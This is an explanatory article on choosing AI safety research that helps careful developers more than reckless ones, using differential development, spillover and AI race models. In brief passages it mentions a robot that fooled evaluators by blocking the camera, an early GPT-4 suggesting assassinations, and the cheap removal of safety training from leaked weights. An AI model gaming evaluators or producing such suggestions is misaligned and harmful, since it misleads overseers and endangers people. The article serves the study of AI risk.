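# Choosing AI safety research that helps careful developers more than reckless ones

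## What it means for research to favour careful developers

AI safety research is technical work meant to reduce the chance that AI systems cause serious harm through accidents or misuse. Much of it concerns alignment, the extent to which a system acts as its developer intended. The companies that build the most capable systems do a good deal of this research, and universities, charities and governments do or fund much of the rest. Because researchers publish many of their results, a method that one company develops often ends up in its competitors' products.

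Those competitors would use it differently. One company might delay a product for months to make it safer, while another might adopt the same method only because it makes the product sell better. Research favours careful developers when it helps companies that will make sacrifices for safety more than it helps companies that will not. A funder who wants to lower the risk from AI has reason to look for such research, because a result that speeds up every developer equally can bring dangerous systems closer, even if it was meant only to make them safer. This idea predates the current AI industry and began as an argument about the order in which technologies arrive.

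### Differential technological development

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that somebody will probably build any technology with large commercial potential, even if it is banned, and that for something like a self-replicating nanobot a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But people can influence how fast various technologies develop, and perhaps in what sequence. Differential technological development is the attempt to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and accelerate beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For example, vaccines and disease sensors should come before biological weapons. Bostrom also wrote that developments that help attack and defence equally are neutral for security, unless responsible countries make them, in which case they are an advantage.

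Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that even if every technology arrives in the end, it still matters when it arrives, who develops it and in what context. He was answering the objection that steering is pointless because somebody will invent whatever is feasible, in passages that the forum summary *Differential technological development* quotes at length. He also explained why a fairly altruistic person might develop something harmful. Suppose a technology gives its inventors a small benefit and imposes a larger harm on everybody. If others will build it anyway, the harm will happen regardless, so an inventor may as well take the benefit. A developer who sincerely worries about AI can reason the same way.

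In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) restated the principle that protective technologies should come before the destructive ones they guard against or, failing that, soon after them. He also warned that one actor's caution helps little if many incautious actors gain access to the same technology soon afterwards.

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea to the academic literature on responsible innovation. Its model was clean energy, where governments reduced the harm from a technology by speeding up its replacement. In their summary of the paper, Sandbrink and colleagues distinguish four categories of technology. The examples below come from co-author Anders Sandberg's chapter in *Differential Technology Development*.

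- Risk-increasing technologies do gradual, unnoticed harm or could cause a catastrophe. Research that makes pathogens more transmissible is a case.
- Safety technologies modify a risk-increasing technology so that it does less damage. Permissive action links, the code locks on nuclear weapons, belong here.
- Defensive technologies lower the risk and leave the dangerous technology as it was, as seat belts and airbags do for cars.
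- Substitute technologies deliver similar benefits with less risk, as solar power does in place of coal.

In AI, training a model to refuse dangerous requests would count as a safety technology, and repairing software before AI-assisted attackers reach it would count as a defensive one. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink, 2024), the journal version of the paper, renamed the approach but kept the categories.

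### Careful and reckless developers

These categories describe technologies, but for AI safety research we also need to describe the people who might use them. A careful developer will give up speed, money or performance to lower the risk of catastrophe. A reckless developer adopts a safety measure only when it also brings a commercial or strategic advantage. Most real organisations fall somewhere between these extremes. For example, a firm willing to accept a three-month delay for the sake of safety will adopt a measure that delays it by one month but reject one that delays it by six. A wholly reckless firm will reject either measure unless it attracts customers.

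A developer can be reckless in this sense without having bad intentions. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) gives several reasons why commercial developers may neglect large-scale risks. Competition can make it rational for each firm to spend less on reducing them. A firm may also keep much of the profit from a system while the rest of the world bears most of the danger. It is also easier to see that a model has become more useful than that it has become less likely to cause a disaster. How careful a developer is therefore depends partly on its circumstances, and can change when a rival catches up or a regulator intervenes.

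The safety tax is the extra cost, delay or loss of performance from building a safe system instead of an unsafe one. Many writers call it the "alignment tax", a phrase Wiktionary traces to a 2019 talk by the researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky. LessWrong's page on the term describes the two extremes. With no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe version. With the maximum tax, making the system safe destroys all its value, so the choice is between an unsafe system and none. Christiano's two remedies are to get developers to accept the tax and to reduce it through research.

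*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) gives a formula for the performance part of the tax. Young assumes that a model represents concepts as directions in a high-dimensional space, with one direction for safety and a subspace for capability. The tax rate is the squared projection of the safety direction onto the capability subspace. For a safety direction of unit length, this equals cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the two. At a right angle the rate is zero, so pushing the model towards safety does not reduce its capability. As the angle shrinks to zero, the rate rises to one. The formula leaves out delay and money, which may be the larger part of the tax for a company in a race.

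Capability spillover, sometimes called a capabilities externality, is the part of a safety result that makes AI systems generally more able or more profitable. Guest and colleagues point out that it is common because a system that more often does what its developer intends is a better product. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer, teaches a model to decline harmful requests and also improves its summaries.

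Reducing the safety tax can increase spillover. A reckless developer is most likely to adopt a safety method if it is profitable, but that profit also pays for the next, more powerful model.

### Three questions that people often merge

When somebody calls a line of research "good for safety", the claim may answer any of these questions:

- Does the work improve safety more than it improves capability?
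- Which developers will adopt it?
- Does it lower total risk, after everyone has reacted to it?

A detector of hidden goals examines a trained model and raises an alarm if training has given the model aims that its answers do not reveal. It adds almost nothing to what the model can do, so it rates very well when research is judged by how much it improves safety relative to capability. A careful developer would hold the model back when the alarm sounded, but the tool is useless to a developer who would release the model anyway. Bostrom notes that risk assessment lowers risk only if it leads to some other countermeasure. Users may also resist a safety tool, as happened with the code locks on nuclear weapons. According to Sandberg, military resentment delayed the locks for many years after they became mandatory, and the military may deliberately have set the codes to all zeros. Even when a careful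 developer does act on the alarm, the effect on total risk depends on whether a developer without a detector takes the lead during the pause.

A method that makes models obey their operator more reliably prevents some accidents, and nearly every developer will want it because obedient models sell. But it helps a secret police force as much as a hospital. Guest and colleagues describe an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not yet to be harmless. When an outside tester posed as an anti-AI radical, the model suggested assassinating leaders of the field, by name. By one measure, that version was well aligned with its user. OpenAI trained it further before release.

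Now suppose that someone finds a fix for a common fault that costs nothing and spares its user some bad publicity. Careful and reckless developers all adopt it. The fix gives no developer an advantage over another, so it does not favour careful developers, but it still reduces total risk. It may reduce risk more than the detector would, because it reaches the systems built by the least careful developers. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* makes a similar point about countries. If the United States and a rival both had AI that could find mutually beneficial treaties, each would benefit from the other having it.

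Helping careful developers is one way to lower risk, but the research that lowers risk most will sometimes help reckless developers too. A method that only careful developers use may also raise total risk if it persuades them to build something they would otherwise not have built.

### Four ways alignment work could do harm

Guest and colleagues wrote for governments, foundations and other bodies that support alignment work in the public interest. They describe four problems that could make such support backfire, ordered roughly by how much damage they expect from each.

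The relative progress problem arises when alignment work advances dangerous capabilities more than it advances the safeguards against them. Alignment work can make systems more useful, so that they earn more money for the next training run and help engineers build their successors. Work on how models function may also suggest better designs. Researchers who want to advance capabilities can get safety grants by describing their projects as safety work, especially when programmes are large and definitions are loose. Warnings about how dangerous AI could become may also persuade people that it is worth having; concern about large-scale risk played some part in the founding of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. According to the paper, however, accidental insights from safety research may add little, because so many people already work on capabilities deliberately.

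Safety research can create a false sense of security even when it has no spillover. Developers may believe that a method has worked when it only appears to have. In one experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to hold its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the human evaluators. A method may also work on present systems but fail on stronger ones. Guest and colleagues suggest it may have been good for the world that Microsoft did not do more to tame its Bing chatbot, whose erratic behaviour alarmed the public but did little damage. A patch that would not have worked on later models might have hidden that warning.

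Better alignment can also push a system into what the paper calls a dangerous valley, where it is safe enough for its developer to want to release it but still too dangerous for everyone else. In an invented example, a developer would gain $1 billion from a release and lose $10 billion in a catastrophe, so it will release the system if the chance of catastrophe is below 10 per cent. Society as a whole would gain $5 billion and lose $1,000 billion, so it should want the release only if the chance is below 0.5 per cent. At a 20 per cent chance, the developer doesn't release the system. If alignment work lowers the chance to 5 per cent, the developer releases it, with an expected loss to society of $50 billion. If the work lowers the chance below 0.5 per cent, the system is past the valley and society should want the release too.

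The valley is widest for a reckless developer, who counts only its own losses, and it closes for one careful enough to count everyone's. Guest and colleagues call this risk compensation, or taking more risk because an activity has become safer. They propose remedies mostly outside the laboratory, such as licences for risky releases and security that stops thieves from copying a model.

In the bad principal problem, successful alignment enables harm because the principal, whoever the system is aligned with, has harmful goals. For example, a totalitarian government could use well-aligned AI for mass surveillance. Misuse by an ordinary customer is different because a commercial chatbot is aligned with the company that made it, and better alignment makes it more likely to refuse a customer's harmful request. That protection lasts only while the company controls the weights, the numbers that make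 up the trained model. By 2023, anyone who obtained the weights of a large language model could remove most of its safety training for a few hundred dollars and become its new principal.

Guest and colleagues thought that funders could mitigate all four problems well enough for alignment work to be highly beneficial, so they did not advise against it. They asked for outside experts and adversarial reviewers to examine each project first.

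### Can anyone sort technologies in advance?

All of this assumes that a funder can tell protective work from dangerous work before the work is done. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Michael Nielsen (2024) doubts that this is as easy as it sounds. A missile shield looks defensive, but a country that has one fears retaliation less and so is more tempted to strike first. A nuclear force that can survive an attack and hit back threatens devastation, but its purpose is to deter attacks. Nielsen's other examples are vaccines, geoengineering and brain-computer interfaces. Some well-informed people have told him that brain-computer interfaces are obviously defensive, and others that they are obviously offensive. In his original 2002 paper, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth hastening, because it would help against nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that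 few people would now call superintelligence protective, and wonders how far such judgements depend on which danger people are discussing at the time.

Defenders of the idea concede much of this. Sandberg recalls that Soviet military censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, which American engineers then used to develop a stealth bomber. But he replies that a judgement that often fails can still be worth making, and that some cases are clear, since solar power is roughly good and a new long-lived poison is roughly bad. Foresight works better when the danger follows from a technology's defining feature, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly enough for people to watch its effects. Sandbrink and colleagues claim only that foreseeing effects and changing the timing are "sometimes viable". In *Metatechnological mapping and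 the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković wants to improve foresight with a map of possible technologies that would show in advance where the dangerous ones lie.

Sandberg's second argument is that when many actors can each go ahead alone, someone will eventually misjudge a harmful technology and build it. But a protective project also needs only one funder to see its value. This is reassuring only if the project really is protective, which is in dispute.

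The defence holds up better for particular results than for whole fields. Sandberg himself says that evaluation is most reliable when a technology acts directly on the problem, and least reliable for general-purpose technologies, of which AI is surely one. We can predict with some confidence what a repair for a known fault will do, but not what "alignment" or "interpretability" (methods for finding out what a model computes internally) will do as a whole. Many of Nielsen's puzzles also depend on who has the technology. A vaccine becomes a weapon when one side withholds it from the other, and the effect of a brain device depends on who owns it. Asking who will adopt a result, and what they will do with it, removes some of the ambiguity left by asking only whether the result is safe or dangerous.

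Nielsen wants more protective technology, and argues that markets supply too little of it when the harm is slow, diffuse or borne by third parties. He asks funders to treat the label "protective" as provisional, seek independent assessments from people with different views, and reassess as circumstances change.

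## How to estimate who gains from a research result

A funder can turn the question of who will adopt a result, and what they will do with it, into a rough calculation. It has five steps:

1. Name the users. List the developers likely to adopt the result, how careful each of them is, and what adoption would cost them.
2. Estimate the safety gain for each user, as a fall in the chance of catastrophe if that developer builds the most advanced system.
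3. Estimate the lost time. If spillover brings dangerous systems closer, everybody has less time to prepare for them.
4. Subtract what others would have done anyway, from the lost time as well as from the gain. The remainder is the counterfactual effect.
5. Compare the answer with the next best use of the same people and money.

### A worked example

Suppose that either a careful or a reckless developer will be in the lead when AI becomes powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Let p be the chance that the careful one leads, c the risk of catastrophe if it does, and r the risk if the reckless one does. The total risk R is then

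R = p·c + (1 − p)·r

In this illustrative example, p starts at 0.6, c at 0.10 and r at 0.40. The careful developer contributes 0.06 to R and the reckless one 0.16, so R is 22 per cent. A funder has three projects to choose from.

| | p | c | r | Total risk R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No project | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.220 |
| Project A, an audit tool | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.209 |
| Project B, a better training method | 0.60 | 0.105 | 0.405 | 0.225 |
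| Project C, a cheap fix | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.190 |

Project A is a tool for finding dangerous behaviour before release. Only the careful developer acts on what it finds, which cuts c from 0.10 to 0.07. But audits and repairs take time, so the careful developer's chance of leading, p, falls by 2 points. The project still lowers total risk, and would do so for any drop in p smaller than about 5.5 points. With c at 0.07, total risk is 0.40 − 0.33p, which rises above the original 0.22 only if p falls below about 0.545.

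Project B makes every developer's models better behaved, which cuts both c and r by 0.02. It also makes the models more capable, so dangerous systems arrive sooner, and the lost preparation time adds 0.025 to both. Each therefore rises by 0.005, and total risk goes up despite the safety gain.

Project C finds a fix for a common fault, and the fix takes so little effort that everyone adopts it. The project gives neither side an advantage, but it is by far the best of the three. It lowers the total risk by 3 points, 2.4 of which come from the reckless developer, which had much more risk to remove.

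The formula is crude because it allows for only two kinds of developer and one leader, and it ignores risk compensation. It is useful for showing which guess a decision depends on. For Project A, that is how much delay the audits cause. For Project B, it is how much harm lost time does, and for Project C, it is whether somebody else would have made the repair.

### Safety per unit of spillover

People who work on AI safety often use a shortcut called the dual-useness ratio, which is the amount of safety a project produces divided by how much it speeds up dangerous AI. The ratio is better than sorting research into "safety" and "capabilities", because most practical alignment methods contribute to both.

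A project can do more harm than good even if its ratio of friendly AI research to general AI research is above one. *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects* (Gooen and Shovelain, 2015) explains why. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do every intellectual task a human can, and friendly AI (FAI) is a system with values that humans would favour. Suppose the world needs another 200 units of general research to build an AGI, and another 2,000 units of friendly research to build a friendly one. If the 200 units are finished first, the AGI will be unfriendly. Friendly research therefore has to advance ten times as fast as general research, and any project that produces fewer than ten units of friendly research for each unit of general research makes the shortfall worse.

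Gooen and Shovelain apply this standard to three imaginary projects. A simulation of a rat's brain yields six units of friendly research per unit of general research, so it does net harm even though most of its output is friendly research. A mathematics paper with a ratio of 11 and technical advocacy with a ratio of 14 both pass. If the world needed 2,000 units of friendly research and only 20 of general research, the required ratio would be 100 and all three would fail.

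This model assumes that everything depends on which threshold the world reaches first. One commenter on the post called that the model's most controversial assumption and hoped it was false. If developers have years to work with an early AGI and correct it, a project that falls short of the required ratio may still help. The model also uses units that nobody knows how to count.

The ratio of safety to spillover, even if measured perfectly, leaves out the size of the project. A project's value can be written as S − X·K, where S is the safety it produces, K is its spillover, and X is the amount of safety needed to make up for one unit of spillover. A small project with S = 1 and K = 0 has an infinite ratio but a value of only 1. A larger project with S = 10 and K = 1 has a value of 10 − X, so it is better if X is below 9. Its value is 0 with Gooen and Shovelain's X of 10, but 8 with an X of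 2. The choice therefore depends on X, which in turn depends on how much harm lost time does.

The ratio also ignores the users. It cannot distinguish Projects A and C because neither has any spillover, yet Project C lowers total risk by more than twice as much as Project A. Research that is harmless but useless also passes the test, so a funder who selects strictly for low spillover may end up funding a lot of it.

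### What lost time costs

In *A note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares objects to researchers who defend their work by claiming that it advances alignment more than capabilities. Some alignment research goes faster when more people join, but some is serial, meaning that it takes a certain number of calendar years however many people work on it. Soares thinks that most work defended this way does more harm than good, because it uses up the time that serial research needs.

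In his example, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years. Researchers can divide 900 of these into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four parts that four people could work on in parallel, but each part takes at least 25 years. If AGI is 26 years away, there is one year to spare. A project that brings AGI two years closer is then fatal because it leaves only 24 years, even if it completes all 900 person-years of the divisible work.

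As a rule of thumb, Soares treats observing how current models behave as divisible, because many people can make observations at once. He considers working out the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals more serial. He notes that mathematics and physics have sometimes had to train a whole generation in flawed concepts before anyone could see how to replace them.

The example shows how lost time could outweigh a great deal of useful work, but Soares chose numbers that make two years decisive. Losing two years would do no harm if AGI were 40 years away, and the serial work would fail anyway if AGI were ten years away. Since nobody knows the date, a funder has to work with probabilities. Suppose that AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 10 and 40 years from now. The 25-year work then has a 50 per cent chance of finishing first. Bringing every possible date forward by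 two years cuts that chance to 43 per cent, while bringing them forward by one month cuts it by about 0.3 of a percentage point. So before rejecting a project because of serial time, we need to know whether it would bring AGI forward by years or weeks.

Several readers of the post asked Soares for numbers of this kind. One suggested that building AGI may need serial research too. If so, safety researchers who contribute only to the divisible part of capability work hardly bring AGI closer. Another pointed out that all of Soares's examples come from theory, whereas engineering divides well among many people, citing the speed of technical progress in wartime. The reply was that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle, and that many engineers could help once somebody had worked that out. A further objection was that divisible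 work may be how researchers discover which serial problems are worth 25 years of work.

People disagree about how much alignment research has to be done serially. A forum thread, *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research*, traces the claim that safety work is harder to divide to Eliezer Yudkowsky, and points to an interview in which Paul Christiano appears to reject it.

AI systems that do research change the calculation. Running a thousand copies of a model is like hiring a thousand people, which helps with the divisible work but does little for the serial work. But an AI researcher may also think faster than a person. Suppose that in Soares's example AI takes over the serial work in year 20 and does it five times as fast. The last five years of work then take one year and finish in year 21, five years before AGI. Suppose also that a project brings both the AI researchers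 and AGI forward by two years. The AI researchers start in year 18 and finish the remaining seven years of work in about a year and five months, by the middle of year 19. AGI arrives in year 24. Losing two years, which left too little time for the serial work in the original example, now shortens the margin before AGI by only a few months.

This depends on AI becoming good at conceptual work well before it becomes dangerous, which may require developers to train it deliberately for philosophy and safety research. Capability research has clear measures of progress, such as benchmark results and training costs, so AI may speed it up first and leave no time between the two. One of Soares's readers hoped for an "alignment escape velocity", in which each generation of aligned AI helps to align the next one in time, but thought that in practice developers would probably have to agree not to build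 systems more powerful than they knew how to align. AI research labour therefore weakens the case for protecting every year of serial time now, but strengthens the case for protecting the period in which AI can do good safety research and can still be controlled.

### How much time safety research costs

Suppose that one AI researcher in ten works on safety, and that none of these safety researchers considers spillover. As a rough estimate, they together speed up AI progress by less than 1 per cent. The same number of people working full time on capabilities might add only 3 per cent, because they would duplicate one another's ideas and compete for the same computers. Safety researchers are not trying to speed up progress, so they should add less.

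These percentages are guesses, but they are useful for checking other guesses. Progress that is 1 per cent faster for ten years saves about five weeks. If AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 10 and 40 years from now, as above, losing five weeks adds about 0.3 of a point of risk, and that is the effect of the whole field's spillover. To add the 2.5 points attributed to lost time in Project B, a single project would have to bring AGI nine months closer. Few research projects could do that, so a funder who gets an answer like Project B's should recheck the figure for lost time.

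A few could, however, and an average hides them. The estimate covers only accidental spillover. It leaves out people who deliberately work on capabilities because they expect that to help safety, and people who found AI companies out of concern about AI. It also doesn't settle what happens when a safety method leads to a product that attracts large new investments, which is what people dispute about ChatGPT.

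Staff at Conjecture, an AI safety company, argue in *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* that small accelerations of AI progress are more dangerous than they look, because progress compounds. They draw capability as an exponential curve, on which a small early push makes a large difference later and lethal AI arrives much sooner. They add that if every alignment researcher excuses a small acceleration, the accelerations will quickly add up.

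A reader replied that the first point is false under the post's own model. If capability C grows exponentially (dC/dt = kC), a push brings the danger closer by exactly the time the rest of the field would have needed to make the same progress, and compounding does not bring it any closer. For example, if capability doubles every year, a result that raises it by 1 per cent brings every later level forward by about five days, whether the result comes early or late. The reader also estimated that the "small" push in the drawing equals a third to a half of all the progress remaining before catastrophe.

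Early spillover does more harm than late spillover if progress speeds up further progress strongly enough to make growth faster than exponential. For example, if capability C grows according to dC/dt = kC², it rises without limit at a finite date. Raising capability by 1 per cent brings that date forward by about 1 per cent of the time left, which is ten weeks when 20 years remain and one week when 2 years remain. This is one reason to take spillover more seriously if AI begins to do much of the research on AI. The 1 per cent figure already combines everyone's small accelerations.

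Other considerations make early spillover less harmful. A result that makes today's models look a year more advanced may bring AGI forward by only half a year, because chip factories, data centres and investment grow at their own pace. Time is also probably worth more close to the danger than it is now, since more people will be working on safety, with better systems to study. A funder can allow for this by giving more weight to a week lost in the final years than to a week lost today.

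### Whether others would have done it anyway

How much safety and capability a project produces matters less than how much would be missing without it. Thousands of well-paid people are looking for ways to make AI more capable, so if one of them doesn't find an improvement, another probably will soon. Far fewer people work on safety, so if a safety project isn't done, its results may not appear for years. A project can therefore be worth doing even if it produces a lot of capability relative to safety.

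In the formula, this means discounting both the safety gain and the risk added by lost time by the share that others would have supplied anyway. Suppose that share is 80 per cent for Project B's spillover but only 40 per cent for its safety gain. The project then removes 0.012 of risk through its safety gain and adds 0.005 through lost time. Total risk falls from 0.22 to 0.213, so the project, which was harmful before discounting, is now worthwhile.

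Christiano has applied this reasoning to RLHF, the training method based on human preferences that he helped develop. He argues, in a passage quoted in Conjecture's post *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, that RLHF mattered little commercially at the time, and that as it came to matter more, it also became more certain that somebody would have developed it. The post replies that research isn't an efficient market. Before ChatGPT, the few researchers at the cutting edge faced little commercial pressure, and an idea that seemed obvious to one of them was not obvious to all. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. A small circle of people around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, knew the technique a few years before it became widely known. Once it was public, AI companies trained their models to use it, which made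 the models considerably more capable.

The example shows where the general argument is weak, though it doesn't refute it. A result's replaceability depends on how much later someone else would have found it, which could be a few weeks for a small improvement to a method that many teams use, or years for an idea that few people are pursuing. Unusual research is less likely to speed up AI, but it may speed it up more when it does. Large discounts for spillover are therefore safer for work close to the mainstream. Competition also matters, so a discount that was too large when a few teams worked on language models may be reasonable when dozens of companies are competing to improve them.

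The claim that safety results are hard to replace needs the same scrutiny, because some safety work is good business.

### What companies will do unaided

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) is the best available guide to estimating who gains from a research result. It categorizes 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Because companies do not publish everything, it also examines what each company would gain from the work, considering reputation, regulation and whether the research would make the company's own systems better products.

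| Kind of research | Papers | What attracts or deters companies | Company effort that Delaney and colleagues expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better training on human feedback | 31 | Makes models more helpful | Stays high |
| Interpretability | 19 | Attracts staff; may lead to better designs | Stays high |
| Robustness (reliable behaviour on unusual inputs) | 10 | Opens high-stakes markets | Stays high |
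| Safety evaluations | 9 | Regulators increasingly require them | Stays high |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Remedies may limit useful autonomy | Rises if the problem appears |
| Honest AI | 3 | Makes products more reliable | Rises if results are promising |
| Safety by design (building on safer foundations than current methods) | 2 | Pays off late, if ever | Stays low |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | Helps with privacy law | Rises somewhat |
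| Model organisms (models made to misbehave for study) | 1 | Bad publicity and legal liability | Stays low |
| Multi-agent safety (risks when AI systems interact) | 0 | Hard to say whose fault a failure is | Stays low |
| Control (limiting the harm a misaligned model can do) | 0 | Could make it possible to use models nobody fully trusts | Rises if outsiders show that it works |

Applying this to a proposal means asking whether the work would protect a company's reputation, help it comply with a law or improve its product, and how soon. Broad categories are too coarse for this. Training on human feedback is the most crowded row in the table, but it includes debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. Debate wasn't ready for use in products, so Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on methods they could use sooner. A proposal to improve RLHF would therefore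 probably duplicate what companies will do, while one on debate may not.

The number of papers can be misleading. Companies have reason to keep work on robustness secret, since publishing a defence may help attackers get round it, so the ten papers probably understate the effort. A company may also hide work on honesty that would give it a commercial lead. Research that companies neglect may also be funded by others. For example, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has put £59 million into one kind of safety by design.

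Outside funding can be worthwhile even in research areas where companies are already active. For example, a company that designs its own safety evaluations has a motive to make them easy to pass. Delaney and colleagues therefore favour independent work on evaluations no matter how much companies do themselves, because replacing a company's evaluation with an independent one changes the result.

The predictions are less reliable than the method. The data end in July 2024, so a funder should repeat the count with recent papers. Delaney and colleagues also left the values of employees and founders out of their analysis, although these sometimes matter. Anthropic's researchers, for example, pioneered the study of model organisms even though this appears to go against the company's commercial interest. Delaney and colleagues did not assess which research was promising or which might do harm, so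 their study helps only with the fourth step of the procedure.

Commercial usefulness can both raise and lower a funder's estimate of a project's benefit. A useful safety method will spread to reckless developers, which is why Project C did so well, but companies are also more likely to develop it without help. If there is a 62 per cent chance that companies would have made Project C's repair in time, its expected benefit falls from 3 points to about 1.1, the same as Project A's. Above that chance, Project A's audit tool is the better investment, provided that nobody else would have built it.

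The most valuable projects of this kind are fixes that every developer would use but none has enough reason to produce. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes one way this can happen, using a game-theoretic model in which one company supplies a language model to several competing firms that build products on it. Competition generally makes those firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The supplier may invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full value its safety work creates for others. If that is right, outside funding for safety adds more when spent on the underlying model than on the finished products. The paper deals with harms such as toxic output, misuse and misinformation, and the incentives for preventing a rare catastrophe could differ.

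Nielsen's point about harm to third parties also applies here. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI-generated sexual images made without the victims' consent, where the victims suffer harm that the developer does not. We should expect companies to fix faults that annoy their users, but be much less confident that they will fix faults that hurt other people.

### Signs of a motivated estimate

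Because so many of the inputs are guesses, a person who wants to do a project can usually find numbers that justify it. One sign of this is when a researcher discounts the capability gain because someone else would soon have discovered it, but counts the safety gain in full, even though the same competitors would sometimes have produced both.

Another reason to distrust an estimate is that the project only just passes. Someone who joins an AI company to work on alignment may look for a project with a good dual-useness ratio, fail to find one, and settle for one whose ratio is just good enough to defend to their friends. An estimate is also suspect if it compares the project only with doing nothing, because the same person could usually do something else.

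Changing the inputs shows whether the conclusion depends on them. If p starts at 0.3 instead of 0.6, the benefit of Project A falls from 1.1 points to about 0.2, while the benefit of Project C rises from 3 points to 4.5. Someone who is equally enthusiastic about the audit tool in both cases isn't relying on the estimate.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* recommends a stricter rule, that the case for advancing capabilities in the name of safety should be overwhelming. It argues that work on capabilities brings money, publications and prestige, so people will find arguments for it faster than arguments against it. A critic who had worked on alignment at DeepMind did not recognise these incentives and listed different pressures on alignment researchers: discomfort at contributing to a possible catastrophe, the approval of colleagues who value safety work, and a preference for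 philosophical or mathematical puzzles over engineering. Those pressures can distort an estimate too. A researcher who prefers theory has a motive to exaggerate the harm from spillover, and a funder who fears blame for speeding up AI may reject a project like C without working out what would be lost.

It is better to write down each input with a range before choosing the project, and then show them to someone who would rather spend the money on something else, than to set a higher standard of proof for one side, which doesn't correct both kinds of error.

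## How competitors respond when safety gets cheaper

Developers may behave differently once safety is easier to achieve, so an estimate that correctly predicts who will adopt a safety result can still be wrong about its effect. Modeling Cooperation, a group that builds models of AI competition, describes a scenario in which researchers find a way to align many AI systems with little loss of performance and explain it to every company and government. Several years later, the systems that companies deploy are as risky as before. Models of AI races suggest when to expect this outcome.

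### A race in which caution costs speed

Many later models build on the one that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) set out in *Racing to the Precipice*, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. It has five variables:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ.
- μ measures how much capability matters compared with caution. When μ is high, a team gains little by skimping on safety.
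- s is the level of safety that a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

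Suppose that no team knows how capable anybody is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s·e more to it than losing. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and it has now added ε to the risk that such a win ends in disaster. The gain and the cost balance when

s = μ/(e·n)

or at total safety, if the formula gives more than 1. For two teams with e and μ both equal to 1, s is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. If the two teams mind each other's success only half as much, it falls to zero.

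Information makes the race more dangerous in the two-team example. The risk rises to 67 per cent if each team learns its own capability, and stays there if both capabilities become public. When they are public, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the next team, so the narrower the lead, the more risk the leader takes. This finding depends on the details of the model. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites later work in which publishing capabilities lowers risk unless the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

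All these formulas are theorems, so they hold for any race that fits the assumptions, but we can't use them to determine whether AI companies are in such a race.

In this model, a safety breakthrough that halves the speed a team gives up for each unit of safety has the same effect as doubling μ. It cuts the risk from 50 per cent to zero with two teams, and from 80 to 60 per cent with five. Each team gives up as much speed as before and gets twice as much safety. Something else must therefore explain the puzzle.

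### Spending the safety gain on performance

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive version of a model in which a breakthrough can fail. The model starts from a curve showing the highest performance a firm can reach at each level of safety. A firm that accepts more risk can build a more capable system and will earn more if nothing goes wrong.

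A safety breakthrough makes a system with the same performance safer. But the firm can also trade safety for more capability, and so can its rivals. This response, called risk compensation, usually offsets only part of the benefit of seat belts and cycle helmets. According to Modeling Cooperation, competition between AI companies can eliminate the benefit of a safety breakthrough completely.

A simpler example shows how. Two equally strong firms each choose a performance level p, and the winner's system causes a disaster with probability a·p, where a is the danger per unit of performance. Each firm's chance of winning is proportional to its performance. A successful system is worth p to the winner and nothing to the loser. If firm 1 chooses p₁ and firm 2 chooses p₂, firm 1 maximises

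p₁/(p₁ + p₂) × (1 − a·p₁) × p₁

and firm 2 does the same with the numbers reversed. Both end up where a·p = 0.6. The risk is therefore 60 per cent whatever the value of a, because each firm responds to a safer method by building a proportionally more powerful system.

This stops at the performance boundary, the level beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive. Suppose that the boundary is at p = 8.

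| Danger per unit of performance | Firms that weigh the risk | Firms that ignore the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | performance 6, risk 60% | performance 8, risk 80% |
| 8% | performance 7.5, risk 60% | performance 8, risk 64% |
| 5% | performance 8, risk 40% | performance 8, risk 40% |

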